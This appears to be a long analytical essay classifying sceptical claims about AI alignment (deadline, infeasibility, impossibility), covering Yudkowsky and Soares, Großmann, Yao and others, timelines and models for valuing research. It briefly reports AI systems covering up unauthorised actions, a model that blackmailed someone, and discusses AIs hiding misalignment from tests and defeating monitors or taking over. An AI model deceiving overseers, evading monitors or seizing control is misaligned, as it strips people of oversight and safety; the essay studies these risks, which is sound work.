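People could check a proposal better by splitting it into parts small enough to examine, using a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's work, or demanding a proof that people can follow. Each measure has limits. A proposal can fail because of how its parts interact, and a second AI might share the first one's blind spots or cooperate with it. A proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved, which nobody has. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about all such measures, and argues in *AGI Ruin* that no AGI output that people could check would be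 powerful enough to save the world after they had checked it.

That argument is strongest if a single AI must produce the whole solution at once. It holds only if every AI capable of helping is already too dangerous to use, and the work of Chen and colleagues is evidence against this for the easier parts of the problem. People might use a system they understand fairly well, and that is weaker than a superintelligence, to help build tools for checking a slightly stronger one. The sceptic can reply that an error at any step could carry over to all the later ones. If each of 20 steps had an independent 2 per cent chance of introducing an undetected error, there would be a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Whether the plan is safe enough therefore depends on how well people can check each step.

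One of the main ways to check an AI researcher is to read the reasoning it writes as it works, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those methods succeed, people could detect that an AI researcher intends to deceive them even when its proposal is too difficult for them to judge, though the methods would not catch honest mistakes.

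## Who argues that alignment will not be solved in time?

People might be able to solve alignment, alone or with the help of AI, and still finish too late. The best-known defenders of this deadline claim are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Neither argues in his writings that alignment is impossible, though their pessimism makes their position easy to mistake for that claim.

### A textbook from the future

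*AGI Ruin* denies that alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks that if we received a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. On this view, most of D comes from finding the ideas rather than using them.

Yudkowsky's example is a change in how engineers build neural networks. Each artificial neuron passes its result through a function. In the field's first decades, most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that weakens the training signal as it travels back through many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects people to attempt superintelligence with similarly flawed early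 alignment methods, before researchers have found and tested better ones.

Yudkowsky also writes that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for "merely human science and engineering" to solve given 100 years and unlimited retries. Later in the essay, he calls two approaches to alignment "unsolvable": giving an AI exactly the values that people would have on reflection, and building one that accepts correction without sharing those values. In context this is not an impossibility claim, because he has already said that the whole list concerns what people are not on course to do in time and at the first attempt.

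So time and retries are both scarce. Time is short because computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops everywhere.

A failed attempt at aligning a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, so nobody could try again. A later deadline does not change this. Suppose researchers have many promising designs, one in twenty of which would work, and can find out which only by running a superintelligence. If they could go back four years after every disaster, as Yudkowsky imagines, a century would allow 25 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be 72 per cent. With a single attempt the chance is 5 per cent, whether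 they make it in 2030 or in 2130.

Extra time helps in that situation only if researchers use it to learn which designs work without running them. The textbook shows that Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle, since its readers would succeed without first failing. But his statement about human science assumes both 100 years and unlimited retries. He says that a shortage of either alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards, and does not say whether people could meet it.

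### The 2025 book and the call for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its thesis is that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. *Resources for Chapter 10*, part of the book's online supplement, defines alignment as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. That chapter is called "A Cursed Problem". According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, it compares alignment to three kinds of engineering:

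- Space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach them.
- Nuclear reactors, where a reaction can run away faster than the operators can respond.
- Computer security, where an intelligent attacker looks for the one case that the designers overlooked.

The next chapter is called "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Alchemists were often sure that they had learned how to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, that alignment researchers are just as bad at telling a real solution from an imagined one.

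The same page says the problem does not look "fundamentally unsolvable" to them. *IABIED Book Review* also reports that they think alignment is possible in theory but beyond the skill of today's developers. They therefore do not make the impossibility claim.

But they are gloomier about human ability than the 2022 disclaimer suggests. Kraus quotes the book's conclusion that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". The supplement's preferred remedy is to use biotechnology to produce researchers more capable than Einstein, which "might make it possible at all" to solve the problem if many of them had years or decades to work on it. This comes close to claiming that alignment is infeasible for people as they are now, but Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether the problem is too hard for the best human scientists or only too hard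 for them in the time available. Their pessimism does not contradict *AGI Ruin* either, because *AGI Ruin* allowed unlimited retries and the book allows none.

MIRI's position is a deadline claim. In its description of itself, MIRI says that alignment is "not on track to be solved before" companies build AI smarter than humans, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Its leaders were worried about time by 2017, and by 2020 they doubted that either MIRI's research or the field's would succeed soon enough. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods is catastrophe, and in its June newsletter it urged readers to ask politicians for an international halt.

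A halt "until" alignment is solved makes sense only if alignment can be solved. If it were impossible, development would have to stop for good, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would evade the ban. The international agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose is also meant to last only until development can proceed safely.

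### The argument in four premises

The case for the deadline claim can be set out like this:

1. **Date.** Unless governments prevent it, someone will soon build an AI that could kill everyone.
2. **Pace.** At the present rate, researchers will not know how to align such an AI by then.
3. **Gap.** The systems that people can test safely differ from that AI in ways that matter, so success in tests may not carry over.
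4. **One chance.** If the first such AI is misaligned, people will not get another attempt.

The gap and the single chance make the pace a more serious problem, because researchers must know more in advance. A critic who rejects any one premise can reject the conclusion.

### When will dangerous systems arrive?

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on a particular year. Kraus notes that they are uncertain about timelines and say only that superintelligence will predictably arrive at some point. But "too late" has no meaning without a date, and forecasters disagree widely about that date.

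In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. It asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster thought this had an 80 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens this century, gave a median year of 2047. The median expert's year was 2050. Together, the superforecasters' two figures imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2047.

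The same panel expected some abilities much sooner. The median superforecaster gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The experts' median year was 2030 and the public's was 2037. All three groups answered before the mathematical results of October and November 2026, so their forecasts may have changed since then.

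According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, pushed back their forecast dates for AGI during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. Their organisation's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

These milestones all differ from T, the date of the first dangerous system. An AI might be able to take over before it can outperform top professionals in every occupation, or it might outperform them all and still lose a conflict with humanity.

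A simple model of the missing textbook shows how much the date matters. Suppose that some number of ideas are missing and that researchers find each one independently, taking 30 years on average. The chance of finding a given idea within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/30). The 30-year average is invented, but it fits Yudkowsky's story about ReLUs.

| Years until the first dangerous system | Chance of success if one idea is missing | Chance of success if ten are missing |
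|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 per cent | 1 in 140 million |
| 10 | 28 per cent | 1 in 300,000 |
| 21 (the year 2047) | 50 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 100 | 96 per cent | 70 per cent |

If one idea is missing, the deadline claim is probably true for a system built in ten years but probably false for one built in thirty, when the chance of success is 63 per cent. Alignment is equally hard in both cases. If ten ideas are missing, even the superforecasters' date is far too early, but a century would probably be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to stretch the development of superintelligence from about a year to a decade. The extra time would therefore help a lot if researchers were close to solving alignment, but very little if they were missing ten ideas.

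Faster research has the same effect as a later deadline. If AI assistants made each idea come ten times sooner, five years of research would achieve as much as fifty do now, and the chance of finding all ten ideas in five years would rise from 1 in 140 million to 12 per cent. The model leaves out retries, however. It assumes that researchers recognise a correct idea when they find it, whereas the comparison with alchemy implies that they do not.

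### Is alignment research too slow?

*AGI Ruin* says that the field is not making real progress and could not recognise progress if it happened. Yudkowsky adds that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

Since then some researchers have concluded that alignment work is going well. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress. One reason for such optimism is that language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand those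 values.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's good behaviour shows little about its motives, because developers trained it to behave that way. The most serious objection to this reply is in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize. They argue that no evidence can count against a theory that predicts disaster from future AI but nothing testable about present AI. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, they write, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office.

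They also dispute the evidence the book's supplement offers for "alien" drives, such as a model that blackmailed someone and another that praised Hitler. People do these things too, so in their view the examples better fit a theory of human-like drives.

The dispute is about how well a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment. Suppose an AI is initially as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and an aligned AI has a 99 per cent chance of passing a set of tests. If a misaligned AI would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 9 per cent, but if it would pass 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 49 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently say that good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment.

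But weak evidence should barely change our beliefs. It cannot justify near-certainty that the AI is misaligned, so their confidence has to come from theory, and Barnett and colleagues are right that the theory has had few tests. The cookie comparison is less convincing. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about how people behave when they could poison each other, but nobody has observed a superintelligence that could take over.

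Barnett and colleagues' charge also does not show that researchers will solve alignment in time. If no test on present systems can reveal how a superintelligence would behave, optimists have no more data about its behaviour than pessimists do. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet.

### Would success in tests carry over?

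*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's supplement, states the gap premise most fully. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist being changed, so people can test and correct it. After the gap, it could kill everyone and resist being changed. The most important difference is in the AI's options. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether Bob, a colleague, would make a good dictator by putting him in charge of a town for a while. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good conduct there shows little about what he would do with an army.

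Researchers can try to fool an AI into believing it has a real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI fooled this way is less capable than the one they worry about, and that an imaginary weapon differs from one the AI has built and understands in detail. Researchers might instead read the AI's internal states to predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rest on a theory of its mind that nobody has tested on an AI that could really seize power. Newton's physics passed tests for two centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only signs of error were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

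*AGI Ruin* also estimates how many problems might stay hidden. One problem is that an AI may behave well to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky guesses, admittedly in ignorance, that this is the median problem in order of appearance. About half of all the problems would then first appear after it, when the AI can already conceal them. Researchers have now produced deception in models that are far from superintelligent, which gives them a chance to study it early, but if the guess is right, half the problems have yet to appear.

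Some critics of the book prefer to compare alignment with raising an army that will not stage a coup. A government cannot safely test its generals by giving them a real chance to seize power. It can only observe them in ordinary conditions, train them, divide their commands and hope they stay loyal. Yet many countries have gone generations without a coup, so the inability to test safeguards in the decisive case does not show that they will fail.

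This is a good reply to anyone who infers failure from the gap alone, but it gives less reason to expect success with AI. Soldiers are human, and their families live in the society they would be overthrowing. Governments have also been able to learn from the many coups that did happen and try again, because most people in those countries survived.

Evidence that alignment carries over when an AI's options change would narrow the gap. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on advice improved behaviour in quite different situations. This is a start, although their dilemmas were fictional and the model could not have taken over.

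### Is there only one chance?

Barnett and colleagues accept that people could not correct an all-powerful AI, but they doubt that one will appear suddenly. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and developers can still find and fix problems. They say language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study and the first that could pass a point of no return.

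Leike also expects to improve safeguards step by step as models improve. Garriga-Alonso argues that a new model should not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building it takes a lot of capital, it improves fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that even if progress is continuous, alignment must still carry over from one side of the gap to the other. A commenter there accepts this but says the two sides might be similar in the respects that matter.

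How much warning developers get from gradual progress depends on the goals AI systems already have. If the systems have hostile goals and can hide them, developers get little warning. A bank clerk who intends to steal and is slowly learning to open the safe will seem honest until the first day the theft would succeed. A clerk who really is honest does not become a thief on learning the combination. Similarly, if the last system that could not take over is truly aligned, its slightly more capable successor has a good chance of being aligned too. Iteration is therefore valuable as long as developers can tell whether a system is aligned or is hiding hostile goals. The faster capabilities grow between one model and the next, the less developers can infer from each success about the model that follows.

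People also disagree about how many safeguards have to work. Suppose developers have five techniques, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of carrying over to a dangerous AI. If each technique deals with a different fatal problem, all five must work, and the chance of success is 33 per cent. If all five guard against the same problem and any one is enough, the chance is 99.97 per cent. *AGI Ruin* describes a long list of separate problems, which favours the lower figure. Critics who expect several layers of monitoring to catch the same misbehaviour are closer to the higher one, although an AI clever enough to defeat one monitor might defeat them all.

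### From premises to odds

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so a sceptic who relies on it can be no more confident in the conclusion than in the weakest premise. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. If that could happen only when all four premises are true, each would need to be at least 99.5 per cent likely. The evidence on the date, the gap and the value of iteration does not support anything close to that. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues similarly that AI takeover is plausible, but that Yudkowsky's argument does not justify putting its probability above 98 per cent.

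Even with much less confidence in each premise, the combined probability is alarming. If the date premise had a 60 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others a 60 per cent chance given those before it, all four would hold with a probability of 13 per cent. That is close to Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next decade, which Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports as above 10 per cent. He gave it as a personal view in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* adds that Hubinger sees no clear solution yet for aligning a future superintelligence.

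Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to found modern AI, called 10 per cent "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had long expected gradual progress and a safe outcome, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent does not necessarily believe that alignment will come too late. They could be sure that dangerous systems will arrive within the decade and 90 per cent confident that researchers will align them. Another person could reach the same estimate by thinking that researchers have no chance of finishing in time, but that there is only a one-in-ten chance of a dangerous system being built so soon. If dangerous systems arrived twenty years later, the first person's estimate of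 the eventual risk would hardly change, while the second person's might change completely.

Other researchers think the outcome depends more on effort than on time. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who has written that the risk seems "very elastic" to effort, and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe and aligned AI is possible, but that companies will not build it without regulation. He argues that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors.

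## How can one tell which claim a sceptic is making?

Since people use the word "impossible" for all three claims, it helps more to find out what a sceptic thinks would change the outcome. Four questions usually settle this:

1. Would unlimited time help?
2. Would unlimited computation help?
3. Would a lower standard of success help?
4. Would restricting the systems that people build help?

The first two questions identify the claim. If extra time would be enough, the sceptic is making the deadline claim. If only unlimited computation would be enough, it is the infeasibility claim. For the version of that claim about ability, the test is whether researchers far more capable than any human would help. If none of these would help, the claim is impossibility. "Unlimited time" should mean as long as humanity could actually wait, with the computers and researchers it could actually have, because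 even a slow computer would eventually finish any finite search.

The answers to the last two questions show how broad the claim is. If a lower standard would help, the sceptic has ruled out only a strict form of success, such as certainty. If restrictions would help, people can avoid the problem by building other systems. Anyone who answered "no" to all four questions would believe that nobody can make any AI even moderately safe, which none of the best-known sceptics claims.

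The questions are easy to apply to the halting problem. No amount of time or computation would produce a program that can correctly tell whether any given program will stop. But in 2011 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, pointed out that most real programs that stop do so for simple reasons, so a tool called Terminator can prove that they stop. He added that engineering offers confidence rather than mathematical guarantees. The answers to the last two questions are therefore "yes", and programmers can work despite the theorem.

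Someone who calls alignment "solvable in principle" may be rejecting only the claim that it is impossible. When Remmelt asked what people meant by the phrase, one reply was that a solution exists whether or not humans can find it. Another was that alignment is solved in some logically possible world, which might be one where Abraham Lincoln was never assassinated. A person could accept either reply and still expect alignment to fail for lack of computation, ability or time.

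### Großmann's three claims

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He denies that every alignment problem is unsolvable, although the title sounds like an impossibility claim and one of the paper's headings states that alignment is not solvable. The paper makes three separate claims.

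The first is that alignment is not well defined. People's values differ, conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Judging an AI by its results does not avoid the difficulty. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer in 2000. It would have looked aligned given the knowledge and intentions of the time, but if transformers later caused severe harm, it would count as misaligned under a test based on results. One reply, from Gabriel and Keeling, is that AI could follow principles chosen by a fair process instead of one fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct value system, but objects that people must then define a fair process. Another reply is that developers can manage conflicts between objectives without resolving them. Großmann agrees that they can build useful systems this way, though they would have to keep making choices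 about values.

The second claim is that, even with a clear target, it is "generally infeasible" to build or certify a system that meets it across open-ended deployment. Großmann cites the hardness and undecidability theorems, and adds that training optimises imperfect stand-ins for what people want. In one experiment, optimising such a stand-in more strongly first improved the model's true performance and then made it worse.

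Großmann considers two replies to this claim. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to obtain quantitative guarantees by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann answers that these guarantees hold only if the model and the specification are right, which is a lot to assume in a changing world. The other reply is that approximate alignment may be good enough. Großmann accepts this for many applications but warns that rare failures add up.

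To fail only once in a thousand years, a system that people use a billion times a day needs a failure rate of about one in 365 trillion uses. That rate is still not zero, and how low a system's rate must be depends on how much harm each failure does.

The third claim is that aligned systems could still harm society. In one model of predictive policing, a system sends more police to an area, they observe more crime there, and the system responds by sending still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately. In another study, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution achieved business goals better than single agents, but scored worse on ethics. Großmann acknowledges that no study of this kind shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

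Critics might answer that alignment is meant only to prevent catastrophes. Großmann replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance. Others expect people and institutions to limit the effects of AI, as they do with ordinary technologies. Großmann agrees that institutions matter, but thinks they will change in response to AI and create new risks.

Only the second claim is about whether people can solve a defined problem, so it is the one to put to the test:

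- **Time** would not help, because conditions keep changing. Großmann calls safety an ongoing challenge and warns against waiting for a solution "that may never come".
- **Computation** would remove some of the obstacles, such as the cost of checking a finite network, but not undecidability or a mistaken specification.
- **A lower standard** would help in many applications.
- **Restricting the systems** would help, since narrow alignment can succeed.

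Großmann therefore claims that one very ambitious goal, a general guarantee in an open world, is out of reach. The text supports two readings of this claim. "Not solvable" suggests that no such guarantee can exist, while "generally infeasible" could mean that achieving one would require too many resources.

The paper also criticises MIRI's call to stop AI development until someone solves alignment, on the ground that it treats alignment as something to solve once and for all. Both positions could still be right, because MIRI expects people to miss a lenient standard by the deadline, while Großmann thinks they cannot meet a strict one at all.

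### The wording of *The Alignment Trap*

Yao's paper is harder to classify because its wording is inconsistent. The abstract says that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five "pillars of impossibility", but the discussion section describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

Two of the pillars are about how much computation or data is needed. "Computational Impossibility" refers to Yao's theorem about how much computation it takes to check an AI's safety, so the check would be possible with unlimited computation. Großmann describes the same theorem more carefully, as a result about certain settings and a stringent safety requirement. Under "Statistical Impossibility", Yao argues that learning about rare disasters takes a vast but finite number of real cases, perhaps more than anyone could collect.

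In "Geometric Impossibility", Yao makes the more absolute claim that safe networks have measure zero, so a network chosen at random would have no chance of being safe. The proof is faulty. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's parameters, and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least ε. But then a network with a margin above ε stays safe under any small enough change, so the safe networks around it have positive measure. Yao's own experiment fits this better than the theorem. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 0.372 per cent, or about one in 270, had a hazard probability below 1 per cent.

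In one argument, the "Enumeration Paradox", Yao does claim logical impossibility. People use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules of good behaviour. To teach an AI those rules, Yao says, they would need examples covering every rule in every context, and to produce the examples they would need the list. More time or computation would not remove this circularity. But the argument holds only if a learner masters nothing beyond what its examples cover. Children learn to form sentences they have never heard without first being given a complete grammar. But children also make mistakes, so the paradox does count against *perfect* safety through machine learning, which is all Yao concludes.

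Yao ends with three options. Developers can limit the abilities of AI systems so that checking them stays feasible, which is a "yes" to the fourth question. They can accept a risk that nobody can fully rule out, which is a "yes" to the third. Or they can look for new methods that make systems safe by construction, which would be pointless if no method could work. The paper therefore supports two readings: that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, and that checking powerful systems is infeasible.

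*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the second reading by arguing that the fixed specification, rather than the aim of alignment itself, makes checking intractable. It leaves open whether Yao's theorem would still apply if the specification could change.

### Porter and Ellen on practical unsolvability

Two people can also disagree about which claim a single argument supports. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* presents Landry's argument that self-sufficient machines would evolve to make the Earth uninhabitable. Mitchell Porter, a commenter, agreed that the machines' physical needs would create a real pressure in that direction, but thought that some minds in some worlds would resist it and others would not. Porter therefore considered Landry's points at best arguments for practical unsolvability, not for unsolvability in principle. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would also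 justify doing everything possible to restrict corporate AI development.

Porter did not say whether "practical unsolvability" means that people will never manage to align AI or only that they will not manage it in time. The difference hardly matters for the decision Ellen had in mind. If companies are about to build a system that nobody can align, that is a reason to stop them in either case.

Ellen had not retreated to the infeasibility claim, though. In the same exchange, Ellen argued that as a system grows more complex, it can control a smaller share of its own effects, however intelligent it is. On this view, more computation would make things worse, and more time would give evolution longer to work. Restricting the systems would help, since *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from such machines is not to build them.

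The third question is the difficult one, because *The Control Problem* makes two statements of different strength. The weaker is that nobody can soundly guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below any reasonable limit. The stronger is that this chance approaches certainty in the long term (decades to centuries). The weaker statement does not imply the stronger, just as being unable to guarantee that an untested coin is fair does not imply that it will always land tails.

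Sceptics also differ in the standard they require. Remmelt asked only for a guaranteed high chance of avoiding extinction, but *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* requires a barrier between machines and living things that is "perfect for all time", on the grounds that machines would spread through even a momentary gap and consume everything. If people could close a gap before that happened, the barrier would not have to be perfect.

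### Positions outside the three claims

Some pessimists accept that people could solve alignment in time, but expect competition to stop them from using the solution. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes how developers in a race come to see safety work as an "alignment tax" that slows them down. Suppose two companies are racing to build the first superintelligence, and there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe whichever one succeeds. A company that waits loses the prize and still faces the same risk, because its rival goes ahead. The outcome can then be a disaster even if D is lower than R(T). The remedy would be an agreement to stop the race, or a form of alignment that puts developers at no disadvantage.

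*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, by A. Nobody, can be read in two ways. It calls alignment "structurally impossible" under competitive pressure, which suggests that alignment would be possible without that pressure. But it also says that an AI aligned at first will eventually change its own objectives. If that is true of every AI, ending competition would only delay the disaster.

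Competition might also help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers AI models that aim to improve patients' treatment but also favour particular drug companies. If different models favour different companies, a doctor who consults several of them may do nearly as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This requires some weighted mixture of the models' aims to be close to the doctor's own, so it would fail if all the models had the same fault. The result also concerns the quality of advice, and offers little protection against a system that could seize power.

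Another sceptical claim is that alignment is not enough for safety. Großmann's third claim is of this kind, as is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose influence without any AI scheming to take it. Companies, states and individuals would each hand over more to AI because it was useful to them, and influence gained in one area, such as the economy, would bring influence in others. This is a failure of alignment if alignment means that humanity's intentions prevail, but not necessarily if it means only that each system does what its owner intends. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* similarly presents Landry's argument by supposing that the machines start out aligned. The same argument can therefore be presented as a claim that alignment is insufficient or, if alignment is defined as having to last, that it is impossible.

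The remaining position is that "alignment" is too vague to name a problem anyone could solve. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that researchers do not agree on what "value alignment" means and often leave "values" undefined. On this view D is undefined rather than infinite. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) responds by treating value alignment as a class of problems with a common structure, which it takes from economists' work on people who act on behalf of others. Some versions of the problem are already exact enough that a sceptic cannot dismiss them as vague, however hard they may be to solve. In *AGI Ruin*, for example, Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that completed an important task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

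*Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to marriage, parenting and peace between nations, which people maintain and never solve. A commenter replied that an automated system that could do this maintenance would count as a solution. The comparison is compatible with all three claims, because one can still ask whether people could keep an AI aligned throughout a given year, how much effort that would take, and whether they will know how by then.

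### The main sceptics compared

A refutation in the last column would defeat the sceptic's claim as stated, but would not always show that alignment will succeed. "Two readings" marks a text whose wording supports both readings.

| Sceptic | Claim made | Standard of success | Systems covered | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Impossibility | Complete certainty that people stay safely in control | A superintelligence that keeps improving itself | One such system that people could control with no chance of failure |
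| Rudnick | Impossibility, in every possible world | Control that people bring about and that lasts as long as the AI | Any superintelligence | One possible world in which people have such control |
| Landry and Ellen | Impossibility. Two readings: nobody can guarantee a low risk, or extinction is certain in the long run | Two readings: a guaranteed high chance of human survival, or a barrier that never fails | Self-sufficient machines that keep learning; some texts say any AGI | For the first reading of the claim, a sound upper limit on the risk; for the second, a design with a lasting chance of staying safe |
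| Alfonseca and colleagues | Impossibility of total containment | No harm, and no errors in predicting it | A superintelligence that can run any program | A superintelligence whose design makes its harmful actions predictable |
| Agarwal | Infeasibility of checking, if P differs from NP | A checker that is always right and always fast | All feed-forward networks | A fast method for every such network, which would mean that P equals NP |
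| Yao | Two readings: impossibility through machine learning, or infeasibility of checking | Harmless on every input, or very nearly so | Highly flexible learned systems | For the first reading, a perfectly safe system that learned from incomplete examples; for the second, a fast check that works for all such systems |
| Großmann | Two readings: impossibility or infeasibility of general guarantees | Reliable alignment across open-ended deployment | Complex systems in an open, changing world | A guarantee that still holds when the world changes in unexpected ways |
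| Yudkowsky and Soares | Deadline. Two readings of the 2025 book: too hard in the time available, or too hard for today's humans at all | In *AGI Ruin*, less than a 50 per cent chance of killing over a billion people | The first AI that could kill everyone, built with anything like present methods | Such an AI meeting the standard at the first attempt |

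## How much does each claim reduce the value of alignment research?

All three claims predict failure by T, but they affect the value of research differently. Someone who is 30 per cent sure that alignment is impossible should value research on it 30 per cent less, but being sure that present plans will finish too late may be a reason to value extra research more. Working out the size of each effect requires a way to compare problems and a model of how hard an unsolved problem might be.

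### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Funders often judge a problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness: how much good a solution would do, how far extra effort would advance it, and how little effort it receives now. *ITN framework*, a short history of the method, says that Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the project that became Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. A careers charity later gave the factors exact definitions. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, they are:

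- **Scale:** the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
- **Solvability:** the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar represents.

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra person or dollar. For example, suppose curing a disease would save a million lives, 1,000 people work on it, and 1 per cent more effort would solve 0.1 per cent of the problem. One extra person adds 0.1 per cent to the effort, solves 0.01 per cent of the problem and saves 100 lives. For problems that can't be partly solved, 80,000 Hours treats a 10 per cent chance of a full solution as equal to solving 10 per cent of the problem.

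The impossibility and infeasibility claims are about solvability. The deadline claim also affects neglectedness, because a problem with an early deadline will receive less work in total. 80,000 Hours scores solvability by the share of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve, from 100 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. In principle, a sceptic could therefore lower the estimated value of research ten-thousandfold through this factor alone.

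The result depends on how people define the problem. Stopping chatbots from flattering their users will score far higher on solvability than aligning a superintelligence, and none of the reductions sceptics make to the second score apply to the first.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors depend on each other. Suppose a project is equally likely to have a 90 per cent chance of saving a million lives or a 0.1 per cent chance of saving 8 billion. The expected number of lives saved is about 4.5 million. Multiplying the average chance of success, 45 per cent, by the average stake, 4 billion lives, gives 1.8 billion, which is about 400 times too high. This matters for alignment because success may be hardest in the worlds where failure would be worst.

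### A model of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, designed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten. In the version published by the Global Priorities Project, people have already spent z on a problem without solving it, so D must be larger than z. They think it could be anything up to some limit, y. The model spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which means that D is as likely to lie between 20,000 and 40,000 person-years as between 200,000 and 400,000. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches x is then

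ln(x/z) / ln(y/z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Whenever x doubles, ln(x/z) rises by ln 2, or 0.69, so each doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success: ln 2 / ln(y/z).

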